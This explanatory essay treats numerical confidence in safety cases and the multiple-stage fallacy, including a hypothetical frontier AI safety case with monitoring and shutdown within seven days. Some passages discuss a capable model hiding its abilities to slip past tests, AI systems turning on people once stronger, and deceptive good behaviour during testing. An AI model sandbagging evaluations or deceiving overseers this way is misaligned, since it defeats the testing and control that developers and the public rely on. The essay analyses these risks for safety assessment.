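A Bayesian belief network represents claims in a diagram, with an arrow wherever the probability of one claim depends on another, and gives each claim a table of conditional probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example in which engineers use one specification to write both a program and the answer key for its tests. The specification is 99% likely to be right. If it is, the program has a 99% chance of being right and the key has a 95% chance. If the specification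 is wrong, those chances fall to 50% and 2%.

The dangerous combination is a wrong program and a wrong key, because the program may then pass. Its probability is 0.54%, about six times what it would be if the errors were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby admit they made up these numbers. They also say that software can't derive such a network from a safety case automatically, because the case doesn't record which sub-claims depend on one another.

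By December 2025 they no longer recommended either of their simple rules for general use. In a large argument both rules give very low confidence in the top claim, whatever the argument is like. They now choose a rule according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them. For three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80%, the options are:

| How the sub-claims support the claim | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
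| All must hold, and their relation is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Multiply the confidence | 61% |
| All must hold, and each makes the next more likely | Chain rule (90% × 89% × 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
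| Each supports the whole claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can therefore be consistent with any level of confidence in the case from 55% to 99.7%. An evaluator who knows only the number of sub-claims and the probability of each can't tell how much confidence the case deserves.

Averaging is the easiest rule to misuse. It is correct when one of several situations will arise and the claim is that the system will cope with whichever one does, but not when the claim is that every hazard has been eliminated. If one hazard is 95% likely to have been eliminated and another 50%, the average is 72.5%, but the chance that both have been eliminated can't exceed 50%.

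### One bad claim among twenty-one

Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence that numerical methods of this kind give trustworthy results. They examined twelve proposed techniques and found examples in which nine gave implausible answers. For the other three, they had no published example they could fairly adapt. Little evidence supported the techniques. One had been tested in an experiment with 31 students, and 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed about another expected it to make assessments more accurate.

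One counterexample involves a system with 21 hazards. The technique scores how well the evidence supports each claim, and the evidence for 20 of the hazards scores 0.80. The top claim, that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced all the hazards, scores 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence for one hazard so that it scored only 0.05 in favour of the claim about that hazard and 0.90 against it. The top claim's score fell only to 0.765, and the system still passed. If these scores were probabilities, the top claim could be at most 5% likely.

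They then combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. The score fell to 0.079, and the technique rejected the system. So the verdict depended on how the analyst divided the hazards.

A different technique includes a question about whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. They could get full marks on this question even if the information showed a long record of incompetence.

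Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because evaluators must judge every claim true before they calculate anything. The claim with the bad evidence would fail, and work on the case would stop until someone fixed it. This answer works well when one claim is plainly weak, but less well for a case with many claims that only just pass. If evaluators accept ten independent claims at 95% each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. The author in the preface paradox has the same problem with her 500 claims.

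Another counterexample concerns hazards that nobody has listed. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of a hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, the confidence in the system's safety calculated by a third technique fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby would reject a case with such a list, but their formula would multiply 90% by 0.1%, giving 0.09%, which is too low because a worthless list isn't evidence of danger.

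### Whether a written verdict is enough

Many safety case practitioners don't trust numerical measures of confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. The alternative is to record doubts in words. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so it grows as evaluators identify and eliminate reasons why the argument could be wrong. In Bloomfield's slides for NCC Group (2024), the verdict is also a written statement that the evaluator judges the system adequately safe or unsafe, and the numbers are only for exploring trade-offs.

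Graydon and Holloway add that a number looks precise even when nobody knows how reliable it is. Readers may therefore trust it more than a written judgement based on equally little evidence.

But words can be misleading too. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, when people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, argue that proper risk assessment requires confidence to be expressed as a number.

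Suppose a system's chance of causing a disaster each year is 1 in 100,000 if its safety case is correct and 1 in 100 if the case is wrong. The formula that Ord and colleagues applied to particle colliders then gives a total yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000 if evaluators are 95% sure the case is correct, and 1 in 50,000 if they are 99.9% sure. Evaluators could give the same verdict of "adequately safe" at either level of confidence.

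Engineers can use recorded doubts to decide what to fix next, and one serious doubt is enough to stop a release. But these records are a poor guide to the total risk when many small doubts remain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note that engineers can rarely collect enough evidence to eliminate doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that ten minor concerns might be acceptable where a hundred would not be, which is a rough way of adding doubts.

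### A second line of support

A multi-legged argument gives a claim two or more separate lines of support, in the hope that a mistake in one will not affect the others. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian belief network to study how much confidence a second type of evidence adds in an idealised example.

In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing makes engineers 95% confident that a program has no hidden, unused code, and an automatic analysis of the program's text makes them 90% confident of the same thing. If the two are independent, their doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

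That figure can be too high even if the two methods never make the same mistake. If the engineers were 80% confident before they ran either check, both the 95% and the 90% include that earlier confidence, and multiplying the doubts counts it twice. By Bayes' theorem, their confidence should be 97.7%.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suppose the engineers are only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% the engineers had from testing alone. If the methods overlap completely, the engineers still have that 95%. Weighting the two possibilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

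A shared assumption can undo much of the gain. In the small safety case for an AI model, there was still a 4.1% chance that the model had the ability after it failed the tests. Suppose a team of expert hackers also tries to get the model to help with an attack, and they too would miss the ability 10% of the time. If both methods find nothing and their misses are independent, that chance falls to 0.4%.

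But both methods rely on the model performing as well as it can. Suppose half of each method's misses happen because a capable model hides its ability, and both methods miss every such model. The doubt then falls only to 2.2%, and further tests of the same kind could never bring it below 2.1%. To reduce it further, the developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

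More failures on the tests can even be a bad sign. If the model also fails easy tasks that much weaker models pass, the most likely explanation may be that the test software is broken.

### Seven days to take a model offline

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a hypothetical safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). Their "inability argument" is that the model can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. They expected developers of more capable models to need other arguments, for example that safeguards control a model that could do harm, or that people can trust such a model not to do harm.

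Nobody can test a model for attacks that no one has thought of yet, so part of the case relies on spotting new kinds of attack after release. The developer claims that it can detect one and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support this, each with its own evidence and an assumption about that evidence:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects a new kind of attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
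| Staff update the safety case within five more days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

There is also an 80% chance that no time is lost between the steps. Barrett and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration. The seven inputs multiply to 17%. Their doubts add up to 150%, which is over 100%, so adding them guarantees no minimum for the overall probability. Barrett and colleagues write that both rules assume independence, but only the multiplication rule does.

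To be 95% confident in this small part of the case, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven inputs, or about a 1 in 140 chance of error in each, whichever rule it used. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard, and the full case contains many more claims. They also noted that the same team and budget might be responsible for all three steps, so the steps could fail together.

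Bloomfield and Rushby argued that multiplying is exactly right in this example because each step starts only after the one before has succeeded. They left out the 80% for lost time and got 22%. But the claim is about the total time, so if monitoring takes two days and the update three, the developer can still meet the seven-day limit even though the first sub-claim is false. If the developer met the limit in a quarter of the cases where some step missed its own deadline, the probability would rise from 22% to 41%. Paul found the same mistake in the estimate of AGI by 2043.

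The calculation can still help a developer decide what to investigate first. One objection to the case is that some new kinds of attack have gone undetected for many weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the model online might ignore the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues estimate that answering the first objection would raise the 17% figure to 25%, and answering the second only to 20%.

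A more thorough safety case can get a lower score, because every extra claim adds some doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets evaluators raise the score by hand to compensate. This adjustment is reasonable if the author has split one vague claim into smaller steps with better evidence for each. But if a case scores 95% and the author then states an assumption it had always needed, which is 95% likely to be true, the score rightly falls to about 90%, because the original score left out that doubt.

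Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the probabilities for individual claims from a group of language models instead of a panel of experts, partly because other people could then reproduce the result. But Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reports "medium confidence" is also reproducible. They would also want to know whether different safety cases for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Frontier AI has no long accident record to check the scores against.

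Barrett and colleagues give no figure for confidence in the whole case, and they leave open whether anyone can reach the confidence that the most serious harms would require. Safety standards for cars and aircraft specify how much checking is enough for a given level of risk, but frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett and colleagues wrote. They also knew of no standard guidelines on how frontier AI developers should assess confidence in a safety case.

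## Whether length counts equally against safety and risk arguments

Each extra claim that could be wrong lowers confidence in a safety case, just as each extra premise lowers a risk estimate like Carlsmith's. The forum writer who checked the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers for bias claimed in *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) that multiplying stage probabilities gives systematically low answers. If that is true whatever the subject, a low probability of safety reached by multiplying is as suspect as a low probability of disaster reached the same way.

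### Two sides of one probability

The chance of a catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it add up to 100%, so a mistake that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. Carlsmith's positive version of his premises showed that a conjunctive argument for one side is a disjunctive argument for the other, so choosing which side to write as a list of requirements can influence the answer.

Suppose a cautious forecaster lists six things that must all happen for a catastrophe and gives each a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. She then lists eight things that must all go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance. This gives a 17% chance of survival, and so an 83% chance of catastrophe. Soares's three conditions for survival conflicted with Carlsmith's estimate in a similar way.

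The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* lists Carlsmith's report as conjunctive and a later essay by Soares as disjunctive, and calls both types of model simplifying assumptions. A disaster can often happen by several routes, each with several steps. If there are three independent routes with four even-odds steps each, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 18%. Counting only one route gives about 6%, while counting all three but treating each as a single even-odds step gives 87.5%.

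### Adding up too many routes

A short forum post describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many mutually exclusive ways it could happen, slightly overestimating the probability of each, and adding them up. Noisy estimates can produce the same error without any intent to mislead, as with the system whose five ways to fail had a true total probability of 10% but estimates that added up to 58%.

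The post says that people rarely do this sum explicitly. Instead, they call the case for something disjunctive and let the listener imagine a high total. That makes the mistake harder to catch than Silver's, because he published his six factors. But listing many routes doesn't by itself make a disjunctive argument wrong. As the post says, someone also has to overestimate the probabilities of the individual routes.

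Adding the probabilities of different routes to an outcome overstates its chance when more than one route can occur. Ten independent routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 65%.

Yudkowsky originally called the multiple-stage fallacy the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", after the conjunction fallacy, the error people made about Linda the bank teller. Bentham's Bulldog raised the conjunction fallacy in defence of his five stages. In a passage that Harms quotes, he says people often fail to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs, so "errors are possible in both directions".

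### Two dozen changes at once

Zack M. Davis has written a series of dialogues, including *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, between Simplicia, who is fairly hopeful about AI, and Doomimir, who is almost certain that it will kill everyone. In a later dialogue, Doomimir argues that most AI systems that seem safe while they are weaker than people will turn on people once they are stronger and nobody can correct them. He supposes that two dozen things change between the two situations. Even if developers prepare for three quarters of the changes, he says, some of their solutions will fail on the first try, and the rest of the changes will surprise them.

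Simplicia asks whether Doomimir's argument commits the multiple-stage fallacy, which he has mocked elsewhere. Suppose a claim is really 90% likely, and someone who wants it to look unlikely divides it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. At 95% each, they multiply to 29%. To get back to 90%, each would need to be about 99.6% likely, which sounds wildly overconfident. She asks whether he has a version of the argument that doesn't rely on 24 independent things all having to go right. He calls the question stupid, and she asks the audience instead.

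She is right that the number of changes can't show that survival is improbable. Her diagnosis is slightly off, though, because she takes the need for 99.6% as a clue that the 24 claims aren't independent. The conditional probabilities must average about 99.6% whether or not the claims are linked. The links affect how probable each claim has to be on its own. If all 24 are true or false together, 90% for each is enough.

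In one commenter's extreme example, the jelly beans in a jar are all red, all green or all blue, and the chance of drawing 100 blue ones in a row is one in three.

Doomimir's pessimism may also depend less on the length of his list than on the six changes nobody has prepared for. If the solutions to the other 18 each have an independent 95% chance of working, there is a 40% chance that they all work. If each of the six unforeseen changes also has a 95% chance of being harmless, the overall chance of success is Simplicia's 29%, but at 50% each it falls to 0.6%. So they should be arguing about how dangerous an unforeseen change is likely to be.

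### Why the successes might be linked

Simplicia compares Doomimir's argument to a bad argument about programs that generate pictures. A sceptic could have said that such a program must learn what hands and birds look like, which colours go together and so on, and that nobody could solve all those problems on the first try. The programs exist anyway, because the problems weren't independent.

Another commenter objected that nobody solved them on the first try. The early programs made bizarre pictures, and engineers could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. The comparison shows that one method can solve a long list of problems, but it gives little evidence about whether the method would work the first time, which is Doomimir's worry.

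A third commenter pointed out that language models get much of their good behaviour from imitating people, which also limits them to roughly human ability. If developers need another method to go much further, they could lose the shared cause of their earlier successes just when they are relying on it.

Success in tests can also have a worse explanation. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir describes a con man who repays a $5 loan because he hopes to borrow more. Suppose half of all borrowers are con men, and all borrowers repay $5 loans. After a borrower has repaid ten such loans, the chance that he is a con man is still 50%. Both kinds of borrower pass the early stages equally often, so success there shouldn't raise the later probabilities, as Soares argued it should in general.

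People might also survive even if at least one of the 24 claims is false. One commenter argued that better control methods, such as restrictions on what a hostile AI can do, could keep raising the level of ability at which an AI becomes deadly, so that AI might never reach it. If this has a 30% chance of saving us when at least one claim is false, the chance of survival rises from 29% to 50%. The same commenter called the prospects for controlling superintelligent AI flimsy unless its development pauses, so 30% may be generous.

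### Repairing problems and preventing them

The most useful comment on the dialogue is about a team that notices and fixes problem A, then does the same with problems B and C. The commenter says this record should make us less confident that the team will prevent problem D, whereas a record of preventing A, B and C would give us more hope.

Suppose a team is equally likely to be farsighted, preventing 90% of problems, or reactive, preventing 20%. Before we know its record, it has a 55% chance of preventing the next problem. If the first three problems all happened and the team then fixed them, it is almost certainly reactive, and the chance falls to about 20%. If it prevented all three, the chance rises to 89%.

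In both cases, someone could report that the team had dealt successfully with all three problems. Either record is encouraging for a problem that the team can repair after it appears, but only the record of prevention helps with one that would kill everyone before anybody could respond.

Davis's characters discuss an example of this, in which a program trained to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level kept running right when the coin was elsewhere. Simplicia says moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, because she would have to with a powerful enough system.

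Counting problems also has a weakness, since a team that looks harder will find more of them. A team that found three faults in a laboratory may just have tested better than a team that found none, which may have hardly looked. A reader needs to know who found each problem and whether it had already done harm.

### Every route or only one

Doubts add up in the same way in safety and risk arguments, so any difference between the two must come from the steps themselves or from how people use the result.

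One proposed difference is that a safety claim covers every route to harm, while a risk claim needs only one. A forum essay on testing AI argues that it is hard to prove a model is always aligned, because there may be infinitely many cases to test, but a single counterexample is enough to prove it misaligned.

A night watchman has the same problem with a building that has 40 doors. A critic can prove him wrong by finding one open door, so he has to be right about all 40. If he has checked every door, is 99.5% sure that each is locked, and his errors are independent, he can be only about 82% sure that the whole building is locked.

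One dangerous answer from a model disproves the claim that it always behaves well, but a catastrophe would require several more things to go wrong, just as an open door leads to a burglary only if a burglar tries it, gets past the alarm and leaves before the police arrive. The critic therefore has a large advantage in arguing that a flaw exists, but a much smaller one in arguing about how likely a disaster is.

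An incomplete list also affects the two arguments differently. Omitting a route to harm undermines a safety argument, but not a risk argument's claim that the risk is *at least* a certain size. Omitting an obstacle to harm undermines the risk argument instead. If the critic forgot the alarm, her estimate of the risk is too high, while a watchman who forgot it has only understated the building's safety.

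A safety argument is most vulnerable to overlooking a route to disaster, and a risk argument to overlooking an obstacle. Whether this is worse for safety arguments depends on which omission is more likely, which may vary by subject. With a new technology, the routes nobody has thought of are a serious worry. With a slow-moving disaster that thousands of people would try to stop, a list of obstacles is likely to be incomplete too.

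Some researchers describe a slow disaster in which many small disruptions from AI weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until a modest shock brings them down together. A company that examines only its own model can't rule this out, because no single model has to be very dangerous for it to happen. The length penalty applies here too, though, because the damage has to accumulate, nobody can have repaired it in time, and the collapse has to be permanent.

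### What ten points of doubt can cost

Risk arguments can often withstand much more doubt than safety arguments. Five steps with even odds multiply to about 3%. If the outcome is everyone's death, that chance is enough for serious concern, and Bentham's Bulldog called the situation "very dire" at 2.6%.

Now suppose a developer has an argument that the yearly risk from its system is 1 in 1,000. It has ten steps, and each is 99% certain, so there is up to a 10% chance that the argument fails. If the risk is 5% in that case, the total is:

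0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

That is about six times the figure the developer claimed, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Bringing the risk down to 1 in 1,000 would require an argument with at most a 2% chance of failing, or 0.2% per step, even if the argument would rule out harm completely when sound.

The same amount of doubt would hardly affect the risk argument. If there is a 10% chance that the 3% estimate is based on a mistake, and the risk in that case is only 0.1%, the overall risk falls to about 2.7%. That drop is too small to reassure someone who was worried about 3%.

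This difference comes from how extreme the claim is, not from which side makes it. Someone who says catastrophe is 95% likely is in much the same position as the developer. Unless catastrophe would be likely even if the argument failed, that person's argument can have no more than about a 5% chance of failing, or half a percent per step over ten steps.

Bentham's Bulldog complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't justify extreme pessimism. Harms replies that the book argues for a claim about what would happen, not about how confident its readers should be, and that a non-expert shouldn't become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book. This is a fair defence, but it concedes that the book's argument alone isn't strong enough to support near-certainty.

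The probability needed to justify acting on a risk also depends on the proposed action. A 3% chance of catastrophe easily justifies paying for research, but a worldwide ban on a valuable technology would have far greater downsides, so its supporters may need a higher probability or better evidence that the ban would work.

### Where a failed argument leaves you

People disagree about the prior, the risk estimate they fall back on if an argument fails, more than about almost anything else. The table combines this prior with two arguments. The developer's safety argument has a 90% chance of being sound and implies a 0.1% risk if it is. The risk argument has a 40% chance of being sound and implies a 50% risk if it is.

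| Risk if the argument fails | Total with the safety argument | Total with the risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 50% |

The safety argument's total varies by a factor of more than 50, while the risk argument's total varies by a factor of only 2.5. Two people can accept every step of the developer's argument with the same confidence and still disagree about whether the system is safe enough to use.

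They could try to settle the matter by counting possibilities. Doomimir thinks that nearly all powerful AI systems that could pass our tests would want to kill us. Simplicia replies that a similar count would have predicted that neural networks never work, because an astronomical number of programs fit a network's training examples and nearly all of them fail on new ones. But training favours simple programs, which often do well on new examples. A count is therefore of little use until we know which possibilities training tends to produce. Her reply weakens the case for a very high starting risk, but it doesn't show that training favours good motives.

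Harms says that his pessimism, like Yudkowsky's and Soares's, comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding any. Outsiders can't easily judge how strong this evidence is, because they don't know how many good approaches those researchers tried, or how many people with more hopeful results went to work somewhere else.

### Motives and repeated exposure

Both sides have reasons to choose convenient stages. A developer that wants to release a product can list eight things that must all go wrong before anyone gets hurt. At 50% each, the chance of harm comes out at 0.4%. A critic who wants to stop the release can instead multiply the probabilities of the forecaster's eight requirements for survival and get an 83% chance of disaster.

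The developer usually has more money at stake, and Harms thinks many leaders of AI companies care more about engagement and profit than about making AI deeply ethical. A critic's reputation may depend on the danger being real. These motives are reasons to check a list more carefully, but we can't use them to work out how much to change the estimate. A better reason to be stricter with a developer is that it controls most of the evidence about its own system, so outsiders may be unable to find out what its list leaves out.

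Repeated exposure makes a safety claim harder to satisfy. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 grows to about 2% over 20 years. The yearly risk in the example was 0.59% because the developer's argument might be wrong. That would grow to 11% over 20 years if the years were independent.

But the years aren't independent, because the argument is sound either in every year or in none. If it is sound, the risk over 20 years is 2%. If it is unsound and the yearly risk is 5%, the 20-year risk is 64%. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives about 8%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 90% to 96%, so the risk for the following year is about 0.3%.

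This kind of learning works only if the system stays roughly the same. If the developer replaces it every year with a more capable one, 20 safe years may provide little evidence about the next system. And if a first failure would be fatal, nobody could learn from it.

### Who has to prove what

Bentham's Bulldog puts the burden on people who predict catastrophe and says the number of controversial steps in their story is a reason for scepticism. In another online discussion, critics who had written a paper said they had looked for a sound argument that AI threatens human existence, tried to strengthen the standard one, and failed. They thought believers should at least produce a valid argument whose premises have decent support, though they admitted they might have missed one.

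The best version of this view starts from a low prior. People have predicted the end of the world many times, and preventing this one could mean giving up enormous benefits. If a long argument is the only reason to think the catastrophe is likely, then doubt about each step should count heavily against the argument.

Harms would put the burden of proof on those who expect humans to remain in power. He says their story is "vulnerable from many directions" and that we should be suspicious of anyone who claims to have found them all. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, similarly expects success to require overcoming technical, sociopolitical and moral obstacles. Harms also objects to rejecting an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, since he considers that a problem with one's evidence and not with the idea.

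The strongest argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the harm would be permanent and the people exposed to it never agreed to the risk. The developer also chooses whether to build the system and can run tests that outsiders can't. Britain's safety-case rules already put this burden on the company.

I think Harms's side has the stronger case when a company wants to release a system that could do irreversible harm. But that isn't a reason to start out believing the system is dangerous, because a burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence is inadequate, while a probability should reflect whatever evidence there is.

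Both sides can also fail to meet their burden of proof at the same time. If the best estimate of the risk is 3%, the developer hasn't shown that it is below 1 in 1,000, and the critic hasn't shown that catastrophe is likely. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, and under a rule that puts the burden on the developer, it would not be released.

### Checking either kind of argument

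The same procedure works for both kinds of argument. Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to run its pumps, and we need to estimate the chance that the agent will cause a week-long outage in its first year. Before anyone makes a list, engineers at similar companies estimate directly that this would happen at 40 out of 1,000 such companies, or 4%.

Both sides can be written as conjunctions. An outage might require the agent to send a harmful command (20%), the automatic limits to let it through (10%) and the operators to miss it (25%), which multiplies to 0.5%. The company would be safe if the agent copes with unusual conditions, the limits cover every dangerous command, no hacker takes over the agent and the operators respond in time. At 95% each, these multiply to 81%. Each product is a lower bound, so the chance of an outage is between 0.5% and 19%.

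The next step is to look for shared causes. A faulty pressure sensor could give false readings to the agent, the automatic limits and the operators all at once. If such a fault has a 2% chance of occurring, and the three failures then have chances of 90%, 80% and 70%, the fault leads to an outage about half the time. Averaging over whether the fault occurs raises the estimate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

The next step is to estimate the omitted routes and obstacles. A 1% chance that hackers will use the agent to cause an outage brings the total to about 2.5%. But if repair crews could run the pumps by hand and restore the supply within a week in 60% of cases, the total falls to 1%.

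The last step is to compare the result with the engineers' 4%. If the company thinks there is a one in five chance that its lists have missed something important and the engineers are right, its estimate should be 1.6%. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the agent fails by any of these figures, so the company needn't settle the disagreement before deciding. With a limit of 2%, the agent passes by the company's figure but fails by the engineers', so the company should find out what the engineers expect to go wrong before it hands over the pumps.
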